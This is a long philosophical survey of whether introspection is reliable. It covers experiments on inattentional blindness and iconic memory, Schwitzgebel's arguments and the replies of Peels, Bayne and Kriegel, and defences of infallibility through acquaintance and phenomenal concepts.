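Even if the deniers did have some experience of the object, they needn't have misjudged it, because they were asked whether they had noticed anything *unusual*. Someone who glimpsed a vague mark might honestly say no because she doubted that it counted, or because she didn't want to be asked what it was. She might also worry that saying yes would suggest she hadn't been doing her task. In these cases she may know roughly what she experienced, but her answer doesn't convey it.

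On the other hand, some people who denied seeing the line may have experienced it faintly and sincerely believed they had experienced only the cross, which would be an introspective error. Others may have experienced the line and forgotten it before the question appeared. Forgetting can't explain everything, because people as a group kept enough information to beat chance, but they may have forgotten some of what they saw.

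The experiments can't separate these possibilities, but they show that a "no" to the standard question is poor evidence that a person was completely unaware of something. This is a serious problem for scientists who have used such answers to argue that there is no awareness without attention. The experiments are weaker evidence that people misjudge their own experience, especially as those who answered "no" in Experiment 5 knew very little about what they had missed.

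### More than people can report

In 1960, the psychologist George Sperling published the best-known evidence that people briefly take in more than they can report. He flashed an array of letters, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People could name only about four letters but insisted they had seen more. When Sperling played a high, middle or low tone just after the letters vanished to tell people which row to report, they could name about three of the four letters in that row. Since they didn't know beforehand which row he would choose, about nine of the twelve letters must have been available to them for a moment.

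Psychologists explained this with iconic memory, which *Change blindness* (Simons and Levin, 1997) describes as a short-lived sensory memory that keeps a detailed, picture-like representation. Ned Block argues that people also *experience* most of the letters in detail, and that the limit of about four applies only to what they can hold on to and report. On his view, experience overflows report, so people could experience a changing car or a passing gorilla and be unable to say so afterwards.

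Critics reply that the information in iconic memory may be unconscious until the tone directs attention to it. Before the tone, people might be aware of only a few letters in detail, with a general impression that the rest of the display contains letters too. They would then be right that they had seen more than four things, but wrong if they thought each one had looked distinct.

In a variation on Sperling's experiment, people failed to notice when a letter outside the chosen row was rotated. Some researchers concluded that the participants' expectations had made the letter look upright. Others later suggested a "generic" experience, in which a letter appears to be there without appearing to be any particular letter.

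*An embarrassment of richnesses* argues that neither interpretation makes experience less rich. A letter that wrongly looks upright is still a detailed part of the experience. Someone with a generic experience of an A might still experience its shape, colour and position, and fail only to experience it *as* an A. This second reply is hard to accept in the case of fluent readers, because what makes a mark an A is mostly its shape, and fluent readers who see that shape clearly usually recognise the letter at once. If they don't recognise it, the simplest explanation is that they didn't see its shape clearly.

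Each side has to trust introspection in some places and distrust it in others. Block needs people to be right when they say they saw all the letters, because the letter counts show only that the information was available. But if experience also overflows report in the gorilla experiment, viewers who say they saw nothing unusual have left out a large black figure that was part of their experience. He therefore has to trust people's judgments about how rich their experience is in general, but not about what it contains.

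Critics who think experience is sparse must instead accept the viewer's denial that she saw a gorilla and reject or weaken her claim that the whole scene looked detailed. They must then explain why she should be trusted about what was missing from her experience but not about how much was there.

*An embarrassment of richnesses* suggests a rule for choosing which judgements to trust. If researchers widely agree that experience seems a certain way on reflection, their agreement is evidence that it is that way until stronger evidence appears. The impression of richness passes this test because even people who deny that experience is rich usually agree that it seems rich. The rule is a reasonable starting point, but researchers could share a mistake, and it does little to establish how detailed the experience has to be.

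A moderate view can accept more of what people say. Someone who reports seeing a whole array of letters may be right if she means that letters appeared to fill the display, just as Hawkins's participants were fairly accurate about the general variety of colours in the periphery. Someone who denies seeing a gorilla may be right that nothing looked like a gorilla to her, even if she had some experience of a dark shape passing by. On this view, introspection goes wrong mainly when people fill out their descriptions according to what they expected, for example by claiming that they saw distinct letters or that they saw nothing at all.

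## The wider case against introspection and its defenders

The case against introspection extends beyond inattentional blindness and peripheral vision. In his 2008 paper, discussed above, and his 2011 book *Perplexities of Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel argues that people are badly wrong about most kinds of experience, including emotion, thought and mental imagery. He relies heavily on disagreement between people's reports, because experiences such as joy have no standard test comparable to those for eyesight.

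People who reflect calmly and honestly reach opposed judgements about basic features of experience. Their experiences probably don't differ enough for all of them to be right, which would mean that many of them are wrong. Schwitzgebel can draw this conclusion without showing which side is wrong in a particular dispute, such as the one about how much of the desk looks clear.

The argument works only if the two sides really disagree and aren't just using words differently. It also assumes that people's experiences are broadly alike and that introspection doesn't change those experiences.

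### Joy, anger and the dishes

Schwitzgebel asks whether joy is sometimes in the head and sometimes in the gut, and whether angry people ever literally see red. He also asks whether emotions pass in moments, as Buddhists sometimes say, or linger, as his English-speaking friends usually say. Most people find these questions harder to answer than how many wheels a car has.

The philosopher Uriah Kriegel, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replies that many of these questions are too general for introspection to answer. Anyone can see a chair, but to find out whether all chairs have something in common, people have to compare chairs and reason about them. Whether joy always feels the same is also a question about many occasions, so a wrong answer may come from poor memory or reasoning.

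Schwitzgebel also asks readers to examine a single emotion as they feel it. They recall something that still annoys them, then say whether the feeling is bodily, where it is, and whether it includes images or thoughts. He finds the answers much less obvious than the shape and colour of his desk. Bayne (2015) suggests in *Introspective Insecurity* that some such questions have no sharp answer. Boredom, anxiety and irritation may blend into one another, as day does into night, although people have separate words for them. If so, someone who can't say which of them she feels isn't necessarily introspecting badly.

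In the most persuasive example, Schwitzgebel's wife remarks that he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again. He reflects sincerely, finds no anger, and says so. He thinks he is usually wrong on these occasions, because she reads his face better than he introspects. If he feels angry while denying it, he has made an introspective error. But people can be angry without feeling it at every moment, as when someone stays angry with a colleague for weeks, and Schwitzgebel's face might reveal that kind of anger. He doubts that this explains every such case, and he is probably right, but the example doesn't show that he felt angry when he denied it.

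He also has a motive for denying the anger. He accepts this, but replies that people usually have some such motive when they judge their own emotions. That is a good reason to be careful with reports of unflattering emotions, but it doesn't apply to reports of which of two lines looks longer, because those don't affect anyone's self-image.

### Seventeen votes to eight

People often picture things or hear words in their heads when they think. Philosophers disagree about whether thinking also has a phenomenal character of its own, beyond this imagery and any accompanying feelings. Readers can try to find out by thinking about what they will do next, setting aside any pictures and inner speech, and checking whether there is still something it is like to have the thought.

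In 2002, philosophers of mind at a summer seminar led by David Chalmers and David Hoy in Santa Cruz, California, spent a week mainly on whether thought has a distinctive phenomenal character. In a poll at the end, 17 said that it does and eight said that it doesn't. Schwitzgebel recalls that only he and the philosopher Maja Spener said they didn't know. Psychologists had divided over the same question a century earlier. Titchener held that conscious thought consists of images, while a group of researchers in Würzburg reported thoughts without images.

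The participants had been thinking all week, so they had plenty of examples to examine. Schwitzgebel argues that if introspection were as reliable as sight, they should have agreed about thought as readily as they agreed that there was a table in the room. Either eight of them had overlooked something present in their experience all day, or 17 had invented a kind of experience that doesn't exist.

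Bayne thinks the dispute may be largely verbal. Some philosophers apply the word "phenomenal" to things quite unlike sights, sounds and pains, and others do not. Two people could then agree about everything they find when they introspect and still vote differently. Schwitzgebel replies that the participants didn't see it that way, and that he no longer finds this explanation tempting when he tries the exercise himself.

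His reply isn't conclusive, because people in a verbal dispute often believe they disagree about the facts. To find out whether they do, they would need to describe their experience without using the contested word. For example, both sides might agree that hearing a sentence they understand differs from hearing one in a language they don't know, and disagree only about whether images and feelings account for the whole difference, which is a question of analysis as much as observation.

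Introspection might also be unable to settle the matter. *Cognitive Phenomenology* describes two people, Al and Beth, who try to discover what is in an opaque box by looking at it from outside. They may well disagree, but not because their eyesight is poor. They should admit that they don't know, and perhaps most of the philosophers at Santa Cruz should have done the same. The participants also voted after a week of argument, so the result reflects their theories as well as their introspection. The poll is good evidence that introspection alone hasn't resolved the question, and weaker evidence that eight or more of the participants misperceived their own thoughts.

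### Whether everyone could be right

Schwitzgebel finds it hard to believe that some people's thoughts have a phenomenal character and other people's don't. Human bodies vary, but they share a common design, and it would be strange if two people with similar brains, eyes and behaviour had experiences as different as those of separate species. Bayne points out that people with synaesthesia, some of whom see colours when they hear sounds, do differ from others in striking ways. But he agrees with Schwitzgebel about thought, because an extra category of experience ought to make some difference to how people think and behave, and nobody has found such a difference.

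Introspection may also change experience, so that people's experiences are alike until they introspect. Philosophers have worried about this at least since Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century, and *INTROSPECTIVE ACQUAINTANCE* calls it the "phenomenal modification problem". Titchener distinguished experiences that occur freely from those influenced by an intention to observe them, and warned psychologists not to assume that what was true of the observed experiences was also true of the free ones. While practising one of Titchener's exercises, Schwitzgebel found that his experience of a figure gradually came to match Titchener's description, and he couldn't tell whether he had become a better observer or had changed what he was observing.

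If introspecting changes experience to fit each person's judgement, everyone could be right, but Schwitzgebel thinks this defence has implausible consequences. Someone who says her whole desk looks clear, and a few minutes later says she was mistaken, would have been right the first time and wrong to correct herself. She would also have missed a large change in her experience. And people who report a wide area of clear vision ought to see better at the edges of their visual field, at least while they are introspecting. The early psychologists tried to avoid changing an experience by letting it finish before they described it, but they still disagreed.

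These objections work well against the idea that introspection *always* creates what people report. They don't rule out smaller changes to an experience, which may account for part of the disagreement about fleeting things such as moods and images. As Kriegel points out, introspecting might easily alter the details of an experience but is much less likely to create a new kind of experience. The dispute about thought is over whether a kind of experience exists, so changes of detail don't explain much of it.

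### Imagery, echoes and other experiments

Other critics rely on experiments. Peels (2016), in *The empirical case against introspection*, examines five arguments of this kind and rejects them all.

Some arguments against introspection concern mental imagery. In 1880, Francis Galton asked people to picture their breakfast table. Some described clear and colourful images, while others, including many of his fellow scientists, said they had none. If such reports are accurate, people who report vivid images should do better at tasks that seem to require imagery, such as remembering pictures or working out how a shape would look if it were turned. Schwitzgebel, who thinks there is no link between reported vividness and performance, lists 21 studies that support his view, 10 that count against it and 13 with mixed results. He concludes that people often describe their imagery inaccurately.

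Peels replies that nobody can compare her images with anyone else's. Two people with similar images might rate them differently because they mean different things by "vivid". He also doubts that vivid colours would help anyone rotate a shape in her mind, and he thinks the results are too mixed to support a conclusion. These are good replies. But if vividness ratings can't be compared between people, as the first implies, they may all be true and still be of little use to a researcher who wants to know whose images are more vivid.

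Some of Schwitzgebel's questions about imagery concern only the reader's own experience. He asks readers to picture the front of their house and consider whether the chimney stays vivid while they think about the door, and whether the edges of the image have any colour before they decide to give them one. Bayne considers these questions one of the most serious challenges to trust in introspection. He borrows a partial answer from the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who points out that an image changes with its purpose. Someone who imagines selling the house may picture it differently from someone who imagines repairing it, and someone with no purpose may drift between images. This could explain why people hesitate, but it doesn't establish what the image was like at any given moment. Bayne suspects that some disputes about the richness of imagery do involve introspective error.

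The argument from echolocation is weaker. In an experiment published in 2000, Lawrence Rosenblum, Michael Gordon and Luis Jarquin asked 26 blindfolded, sighted students to use echoes to locate a piece of plasterboard placed at one of four distances, from about 0.9 to 3.7 metres. The researchers then removed it, and the students walked to where they thought it had been. After some training, they could tell the distances apart. Most people would deny that they can hear where a silent object is, and Schwitzgebel and Gordon took such denials as evidence that people are grossly mistaken about their auditory experience.

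As with the card test, though, people can be wrong about an ability without being wrong about their experience. Peels adds that the students may have heard only ordinary sounds, while their brains used small differences in those sounds without producing any experience of a wall. A student who said "I can't hear the wall" would then be right about her experience, even as she walked to the correct spot.

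Peels has a similar answer to the evidence about dreams. In studies from the 1930s to the 1950s, between 9% and 41% of people said that they dreamed in colour. In the studies Peels lists from 1962 onwards, the figure was at least 74%. Schwitzgebel thinks that dreams probably didn't change when films went from black and white to colour, and concludes that many people must have been wrong about their dreams. Peels points out that people answering a questionnaire about dreams rely on memory. When researchers have woken people during REM sleep, a stage associated with dreaming, most have reported colour. But nobody did this when films were mostly black and white, so there is no direct comparison. The figures do suggest that a familiar technology can influence how people describe their past experiences.

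Peels's answer to an experiment by the psychologist Anthony Marcel is less convincing. Participants blinked, pressed a button or spoke to signal whether they felt that a light had come on. They often answered yes with their eyes and no with their hand on the same trial. Peels objects that the change in brightness was slight, and suggests that the way a person responds may affect whether she experiences the light. That suggestion can't easily explain two conflicting answers about the same moment. Some of the blinks may have been automatic responses to light rather than introspective reports.

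The fifth argument is based on inattentional and change blindness. Peels accepts that people may be wrong to think they experience a whole detailed scene at once, but holds that they are right that it *seems* to them that they do. If "seems" only expresses their opinion, however, they may still be wrong about their experience.

Peels claims only to have answered these five arguments and doesn't try to show in the same paper that introspection is reliable. He sets emotion aside and doesn't discuss the dispute about thought. Schwitzgebel's argument from disagreement therefore remains unrefuted, although it has less experimental support than he thought.

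### Wrong answers and no answers

Schwitzgebel points out that people who introspect may reach a false judgement or fail to reach any, just as a secretary can be unreliable by doing a job badly or by not doing it. He doesn't think the difference is deep, because someone who confidently places her joy in her chest might, in a more cautious mood, say she has no idea where it is.

The difference matters when deciding whether to trust a report. A witness who often says "I didn't see" is less useful than one who saw everything, but what she does report may be just as trustworthy. Similarly, if people usually hesitate over the questions they can't answer, the answers they do give could still be mostly right. Some of Schwitzgebel's examples, including his own uncertainty about emotion, show people recognising the limits of what they know.

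A defender might add that introspection was never suited to such difficult questions, and that failing at them doesn't make it unreliable, just as overheating at 120 miles an hour doesn't make a family car unreliable. Schwitzgebel replies that people answer his questions confidently, and that they seem to judge the clarity of their whole visual field by the same process they use for a single colour. This is a serious point, because people who introspect often have no equivalent of a temperature gauge to warn them that they have gone too far. Most of those he asked about the desk felt no hesitation until he gave them exercises to do.

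### Where the fault lies

Kriegel thinks that people in that position introspect accurately on each part of the desk as they look at it, and that they go wrong only in their reasoning, when they combine the results. He uses "introspection" narrowly, to mean only the direct encounter with an experience, and estimates that it is about as reliable as smell but less reliable than sight. People with an ordinary sense of smell can tell a muffin from a brick, but might argue for years about whether two varieties of gardenia smell exactly alike.

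Kriegel concedes that introspection is less reliable than smell if it includes the reasoning that follows a person's access to her experience. Whether an introspective report can be trusted depends on the whole process, because people report their conclusions. His distinction between access and reasoning is still useful, since it may be possible to correct bad reasoning without improving access.

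Spener (2021), in *Naive Introspection in the Philosophy of Perception*, makes a related distinction between *introspective access*, the mental capacity by which a person becomes aware of her own mental states, and an *introspective method*, a deliberate way of using that capacity to investigate the mind. The reliability of each has to be assessed separately. An astronomer with excellent eyesight can still get bad results by pointing the telescope at the wrong part of the sky, and one with mediocre eyesight can get useful results by following a good procedure.

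In Schwitzgebel's exercises, for example, the same people, with the same access to their experience, changed their answer about the desk when they changed how they checked it. Spener argues that early experimental psychologists understood problems of this kind and that present-day philosophers of perception often ignore them. A philosopher may reflect briefly on what it is like to see a tomato and then treat her description as evidence that any theory of perception must account for. Spener concludes only that philosophers should use introspection more carefully, not that they should stop using it.

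Spener's distinction doesn't refute Schwitzgebel, who claims only that introspection is unreliable *as people typically do it*, but it makes his conclusion less discouraging. He says he has seen no robust evidence that training or care would protect people from most errors. Under Spener's approach, researchers would assess each method for each task without first settling whether introspection is reliable in general.

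### Errors with good evidence and errors without

In *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, the philosopher Declan Smithies accepts for the sake of argument that people are often wrong about their experience. He denies that this defeats a broadly Cartesian theory of knowledge, which holds that people have a specially secure kind of justification for beliefs about their own experience.

Smithies distinguishes two kinds of error. A *brute error* is a false belief that a person has properly based on good evidence. Someone who has never heard of the Müller-Lyer illusion and believes that one line is longer makes a brute error, because she has good reason to trust how the lines look. A *basing error* is a false belief that isn't properly based on the person's evidence. Descartes's madman who thinks he is made of glass makes a basing error, because nothing he sees or feels supports that belief.

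In Smithies's view, sight can lead to both kinds of error, but introspection can lead only to basing errors. Visual experience represents objects, and it can give a person good evidence for something false. But a person's evidence that she feels cold is the feeling of cold itself, so she can't have that evidence without feeling cold. So if the man who expected a red-hot poker felt only the cold of the ice cube but judged that he felt heat, he ignored his evidence.

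This has the odd consequence that in disputes such as the one at Santa Cruz, whichever side was right had justification for its view and the other side had none, although everyone had tried equally hard. Smithies answers that this is true only by ideal standards, and that by ordinary standards, which allow for human limitations, the most reasonable response may be to suspend judgement. He also acknowledges that his theory won't satisfy philosophers who think that justification depends on forming beliefs in a reliable way.

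If Smithies is right, the comparison between introspection and perceptual illusions fails in an important respect. But his theory is about what people have justification to believe, and it doesn't help anyone recognise a correct report. A person who makes a basing error may feel as sure as one who doesn't. Knowing that false answers have no introspective justification wouldn't help a psychologist decide which of several conflicting questionnaires to believe.

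### Easy cases and hard cases

Schwitzgebel admits that some introspective judgements are very hard to get wrong, such as those about a vivid pain or a bright colour that someone is looking at directly. But he says that judging introspection by these cases alone "rigs the game". Even pain can be hard to judge, since people may confuse a mild pain with an itch or have trouble showing a dentist exactly where it hurts.

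Bayne replies that judging introspection by the hard cases alone would bias the verdict too. This seems right, and it makes any overall verdict doubtful, because nobody has a fair sample of introspective judgements for calculating how often people are wrong. A sample might consist mostly of answers to philosophers' questions about the nature of thought, or mostly of everyday judgements, such as that a shoe pinches or that the bottom line of an eye chart looks blurred.

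Bayne tries to explain why some cases are easier. He calls an introspective judgement "scaffolded" if the person is also disposed to make a matching judgement about the world. Someone who judges that she has an experience of a red tomato is usually ready to judge that there is a red tomato in front of her. If she only imagines a tomato, she has no matching judgement about the world, and Bayne calls her introspective judgement "freestanding". He suggests that scaffolded judgements are typically more secure because people can use their judgements about the world to check and adjust them. He also argues that if critics count a mismatch between people's reports and their abilities as evidence against introspection, they must count a match as evidence for it.

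His proposal explains why imagery and emotion are harder to introspect than the colour of a tomato. But a matching judgement about the world can also cause an introspective error. People are right that the whole desk has sharp edges and fine grain, and this may be part of why they say it all *looks* sharp. Schwitzgebel similarly wonders whether he says his burrito tastes cheesy partly because he knows it contains cheese.

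The Müller-Lyer illusion raises the opposite difficulty for Bayne. A viewer who has measured the lines judges them equal, so she has no matching judgement about the world to support her report that one looks longer. Yet this is one of the most secure introspective reports. Bayne could reply that she is still somewhat inclined to judge the lines unequal, but her knowledge overrides that inclination. An exception wouldn't refute him anyway, since he says only that scaffolded judgements are *typically* more secure.

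Everyday skills offer another reason to trust the easy cases. Bayne mentions Spener's argument that people rely on accurate introspective judgements when they adjust binoculars or order food in a restaurant. Someone who turns the focusing wheel until a bird stops looking blurred seems to know how the bird looks to her. Schwitzgebel responds that it's an open question how many everyday skills depend on introspection. The birdwatcher may be attending only to the bird, but she doesn't think the bird itself is becoming sharper as she turns the wheel, so it is natural to suppose that she is keeping track of her view of it.

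The hard cases still give some reason for caution about the easy ones, because people can be just as confident in both. One person may feel as certain that her whole desk looks clear as another feels that a tomato looks red. If confidence were the only reason to trust the report about the tomato, the report about the desk would undermine it. But there are other reasons to trust a report of a vivid colour. It concerns one simple feature that stays the same while the person looks again, her answer changes when someone changes the colour, and other people give the same answer. The report that one Müller-Lyer line looks longer has the same advantages. A philosopher at Santa Cruz who reported a special phenomenal character of thought could also look again, but eight of her colleagues still disagreed.

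## Is some awareness of experience immune to error?

The report that a tomato looks red has good evidence behind it, but it can still be false. Some philosophers think that certain judgements about experience cannot be false. Barz's *Infallibility, Acquaintance, and Phenomenal Concepts* describes a revival of this view since about 2000, led by philosophers such as Brie Gertler, David Chalmers and Katalin Balog.

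These philosophers claim infallibility for only a few introspective judgements. Defenders of infallibility have three main arguments that some such judgements cannot be false.

### Whatever feels like pain is pain

In lectures in 1970, the philosopher Saul Kripke compared pain with heat. Heat usually causes a sensation of warmth, but someone could have that sensation without heat. Pain is different, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke was arguing against the view that pains are brain states, but his comparison also suggests an argument for infallibility.

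1. Whatever feels like pain is pain.
2. If a person judges that she is in pain, something feels like pain to her.
3. So if she judges that she is in pain, she is in pain.

Premise 1 is hard to deny for anyone who believes in experiences of pain. Premise 2 is the weak one, because it moves from a judgement to a feeling, and critics of introspection doubt that step. The premise sounds plausible because "it seems to her that she is in pain" can describe either a feeling or an opinion, the same ambiguity that Schwitzgebel found in "appears". Kripke's comparison is about feelings, so it doesn't support premise 2.

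The philosopher John Searle makes the more limited claim that if it consciously seems to him that he is conscious, then he is conscious, because in this case "the existence of the appearance is the reality in question". He argued this in an exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books, which followed his 1995 review of Dennett's work. Searle had asked readers to pinch their left forearms and notice the small pain. Dennett suspects that people are wrong to think they know what they mean by "that feeling", and he treats their confidence as an intuition that science may overturn. Searle replies that the existence of conscious states isn't a matter of intuition.

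Searle's argument depends on the word "consciously". A conscious seeming is already a conscious state, so anyone who has one is conscious. Illusionists would deny that people have seemings of the kind Searle means, but for phenomenal realists the argument is sound. It establishes very little, though. Someone looking at a perfect cross may be certain that she is having a visual experience and still misjudge whether one line looks longer to her. Searle himself says that neurobiology has refuted the common-sense belief that a pain in the arm is located in the arm.

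Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a different worry, that if whatever seems right to a person is right, it makes no sense to talk about being right. Armstrong developed this into an objection to infallibility, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports as "if you can't be wrong, then you can't be right either". This is too strong as a general rule, because nobody can be wrong in thinking that she exists, yet everyone who thinks so is right.

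### Thoughts that make themselves true

A few thoughts, such as "I exist," which Descartes made famous, are true whenever someone thinks them. Some of these thoughts are about the mind.

1. Some judgements are true whenever anyone makes them.
2. "I am thinking" is one of these, because making a judgement is a way of thinking.
3. So nobody can be wrong in judging that she is thinking.

Schwitzgebel accepts the argument but replies that this kind of infallibility is easy to achieve. Anyone who says "I'm speaking" aloud is right, and so is a sailor who signals "I'm holding two flags" in semaphore. "This sentence has five words" is true whenever someone utters it. Getting these statements right takes no skill at finding things out. Similarly, "I am thinking" would be true even if the thought came from a stroke, bad reasoning or indigestion, so its truth doesn't show that introspection is reliable.

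Few interesting judgements about experience make themselves true in this way. "I'm thinking of a pink elephant" might, on a generous view of what counts as thinking of something, but it doesn't commit a person to having a mental picture of an elephant or hearing the words in her head. Judging that she has an image of the Taj Mahal with every arch and spire sharp at once doesn't create that image. Schwitzgebel allows that "I am conscious" may be infallible, since it is hard to see how anyone could judge this unconsciously, but he thinks this would satisfy only someone with modest ambitions for introspection.

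His reply doesn't show that certainty is worthless when it comes from the structure of a thought. Someone looking for a secure foundation for knowledge might not care whether the certainty came from there or from introspection, but the foundation would be tiny. Judging that one Müller-Lyer line looks longer doesn't make it look longer, so this argument doesn't show that a viewer's report of the illusion is immune to error. To show that, a defender needs a closer connection between the judgement and the experience.

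### Being acquainted with an experience

Acquaintance is supposed to provide that connection. Bertrand Russell, who popularized the term, said that people are acquainted with whatever they are directly aware of, without inferring it or knowing any truths about it. In *INTROSPECTIVE ACQUAINTANCE*, the philosopher Anna Giustina contrasts acquaintance with inner sense. When someone sees a lemon, the lemon causes a visual representation that could also occur in a hallucination, with no lemon there. Inner-sense theorists think a pain similarly causes an introspective representation, so a person could have the representation without the pain.

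On the acquaintance view, a pain is part of the awareness of it, or, as Gertler puts it, the awareness "embeds" the pain. A person may have a stomach ache while she is too busy to attend to it, but once she does attend to it, her awareness of the ache could not exist without the ache.

1. When a person attends to her pain, the pain is part of her awareness of it.
2. An awareness that has the pain as a part cannot occur without the pain.
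3. So she cannot have that awareness when she is not in pain.

Premise 1 is a theory of introspection, and people cannot establish it by observation. Even if it is true, Giustina points out, the conclusion excludes introspective hallucination, in which there is no experience at all, but not introspective illusion, in which a person attributes to a real experience a feature it lacks.

Russell similarly wrote that he might describe the objects of his awareness wrongly, and that he was safe from error only if he spoke to himself and used what amounted to private names for them. But people in experiments have to describe their experience to someone else.

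### Awareness and judgement

Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, try to protect awareness of experience from error while admitting that descriptions of experience are often wrong. They borrow Dretske's distinction between perceiving a thing and perceiving a fact about it. A cat can smell burning toast without knowing what toast is. Its owner can also smell *that* the toast is burning, which requires the concepts of toast and burning.

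Giustina and Kriegel think the same distinction applies to introspection. They call a person's awareness of her hunger thing-introspection, and her awareness that what she feels is hunger fact-introspection. If her hunger is mild, she is aware of a mild hunger when she attends to it. But she might not notice *that* it is mild, just as someone can look at the tallest tree in a garden without noticing that it is the tallest.

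A critic could fairly ask whether anyone is ever aware of an experience without classifying it. Giustina, in *Introspection Without Judgment*, imagines a blindfolded person tasting papaya for the first time. She can't recognise the taste as papaya, but she may classify it as sweet or fruity. Giustina therefore changes the example to someone who has just recovered from a lifelong taste-bud disorder and has never tasted anything. This person has no earlier tastes to compare it with, but she can certainly attend to the strange new experience. She could perhaps classify it as "not visual", but Giustina replies that being able to do so doesn't mean she does.

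Giustina and Kriegel then argue that the evidence against introspection concerns only judgements. When Schwitzgebel asks people whether an emotion is bodily or whether their whole desk looks clear, they can answer only by classifying their experience, so any hesitation or mistake may come from the classifying. For example, someone who sips from a can of orange drink and gets chocolate milk may be too surprised to say what she is tasting, although she is fully aware of the taste. Giustina and Kriegel challenge critics to find a mistake that more plausibly comes from the awareness itself. They point out that perception can fail in both ways, since a person may mistake another flying creature for a butterfly or hallucinate a butterfly where there is nothing.

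The challenge is hard for a defender of such awareness to lose. Awareness that involves no classification involves no claim that could be mistaken, so the defender can always blame an error on the next step. But without a claim, this awareness can't by itself serve as evidence about experience. Some introspective judgements may not rest on it at all. The people who said their whole desk looked clear may have been aware of its indistinct edges and misclassified them, or they may never have attended to the edges, so they had nothing to classify and guessed.

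Giustina and Kriegel also explain why the awareness might be infallible. They assume without argument that every experience represents itself, and that this determines what the experience is like. On their view, an experience of red has its reddish character *because* it represents itself as reddish, and to introspect is to shift attention within the experience. In their example, a person watching a sunset gives 80% of her attention to the sunset and 20% to her seeing of it, and these proportions reverse when she introspects.

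On this theory, the awareness can't get the experience wrong, much as a novelist can't get a character's eye colour wrong when she first decides it. Giustina and Kriegel call this *de jure* infallibility and say it requires no special achievement. It holds only if the theory is true, and most critics of introspection would reject the theory. Schwitzgebel thinks examples such as the desk make strong versions of this kind of theory implausible.

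A more serious problem is that a report expresses a judgement. Giustina and Kriegel acknowledge that they haven't shown the step from awareness to judgement to be reliable, so they haven't shown that people's beliefs about their experience are mostly justified. They would be surprised if those beliefs were unreliable, because they think classifying an experience is a fairly modest step. It often is, as when a hungry person judges that she is hungry, but not always. After a week of thinking, the philosophers at Santa Cruz still disagreed about whether their thoughts had a phenomenal character of their own.

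### Concepts that contain an experience

Some philosophers hope to preserve the immunity through that step by finding a concept that cannot be misapplied. Ordinary words do not provide one. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, considers what "red" means when someone looks at an apple and says she is having a red experience. It may mean the quality that red things typically cause in people in her community, or the quality they typically cause in her. If, without her knowing it, red things have always given her the experience that others call green, her statement is false in the first sense but true in the second.

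Chalmers thinks people also have concepts that pick out the quality itself, without reference to apples or other people. His example is Mary, a neuroscientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen colour. When she finally sees red, she learns that red things cause experiences of *this* kind, and her new concept of this kind isn't about what causes it.

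Shiller explains in *Hidden Qualia* why Chalmers thinks some judgements about experience can't be false. What Chalmers calls a direct phenomenal concept contains the experience it refers to. A person who applies such a concept to that same experience can't be wrong, because the experience determines what the concept means. Balog compares such concepts to quotation, in which a word appears between quotation marks to refer to itself.

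Barz accepts that a small class of judgements of this kind may be infallible but denies that acquaintance explains why. In his view, they are infallible because the conditions for making the judgement are enough to make it true. "I am thinking" can't be false for the same reason, so the third argument would be a special case of the second. A defender could answer that acquaintance puts the experience inside the judgement in the first place. That seems reasonable, but the judgement still shares the main weakness of "I am thinking", which is that it has hardly any content.

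The content of an infallible judgement about experience is roughly "this experience is like this". Giustina and Kriegel note that, on Chalmers's account, the concept disappears as soon as the experience does, so nobody could use it to compare today's headache with yesterday's. If a person adds that the experience is painful or reddish, she is comparing it with other experiences and may be wrong. According to Shiller, nobody can even know whether a given belief is of this infallible kind. For this reason, Chalmers says that a person's closeness to her experience, rather than the impossibility of error, justifies the belief.

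### Mistaking cold or pressure for pain

Pain should be the best case for immunity, because people find it hard to imagine being wrong about it. Paul Churchland describes a captured spy whose interrogators have pressed a hot iron briefly against his back 19 times. The twentieth time, they secretly use an ice cube. Churchland expects the spy to react much as before and to think, for a moment, that he is in pain.

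In this thought experiment, as in the one about the red-hot poker, expectation may have changed what the man felt, so that he was briefly in pain. Or he may have felt only cold and classified it as pain. Giustina and Kriegel could accept the second description, since he might have been fully aware of the cold. But he would still have judged that he was in pain when he wasn't, and "I'm in pain" is exactly the kind of report that was supposed to be infallible.

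Giustina and Kriegel take an example from the philosopher David Rosenthal in which a dentist drills into a numbed tooth and the patient reports a dull pain, then later decides that it was only pressure. If the sensation stayed the same throughout, she misclassified it at first. Giustina and Kriegel correctly say that it need not have changed, but it might have. Fear can make a sensation hurt, and the hurt may fade as the patient calms down, so both of her reports could be correct. Or the sensation may lie on the vague border between pressure and dull pain, in which case neither word is clearly wrong.

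Schwitzgebel mentions cases that would be harder for defenders of acquaintance to explain. A football player may sincerely deny that he is hurt. Doctors usually treat psychosomatic pain as real, but Schwitzgebel asks whether some patients sincerely believe in a pain that doesn't exist. If they felt nothing at all, they would have no sensation to misclassify, and the case would be an introspective hallucination. He raises this only as a possibility, and there is no obvious way to test it, because the main evidence that someone is in pain is that she says so.

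In all these cases the mistake, if there is one, is easier to understand as misclassifying a feeling than as failing to feel it, which favours Giustina and Kriegel's view. But this is little help to a dentist deciding whether to give more anaesthetic, who needs to know whether the patient has described the feeling correctly.

### The speckled hen

Someone who glances at a hen with 48 speckles can't say how many speckles she saw, though she could if the hen had three. This is an old problem for acquaintance theories, because she seems equally acquainted with her experience in both cases. Acquaintance alone therefore can't explain why she is entitled to judge that the one hen looks three-speckled but not that the other looks 48-speckled.

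The philosopher Ernest Sosa used this kind of case against an early proposal by Chalmers that having an experience is enough to justify a true belief about it. Shiller illustrates Sosa's point with a grid of grey dots and the claim that no dot in it has a certain shade. The claim is true, but the experience alone doesn't justify a viewer in believing it. She also has to look over the grid carefully.

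Philosophers disagree about what else is required. Sosa says the belief must come from a reliable process. Critics reply by imagining a world in which every hen has 48 speckles. Someone there who always judges that a hen looks 48-speckled would be reliably right, but only by luck, because she would say the same about a hen with 50. Richard Feldman requires her to attend to the relevant feature of her experience. Ted Poston requires her to be directly acquainted with the match between the experience and her belief about it. Both proposals explain why three speckles are easier to judge than 48, but they imply that acquaintance with an experience doesn't give a person knowledge of all its features.

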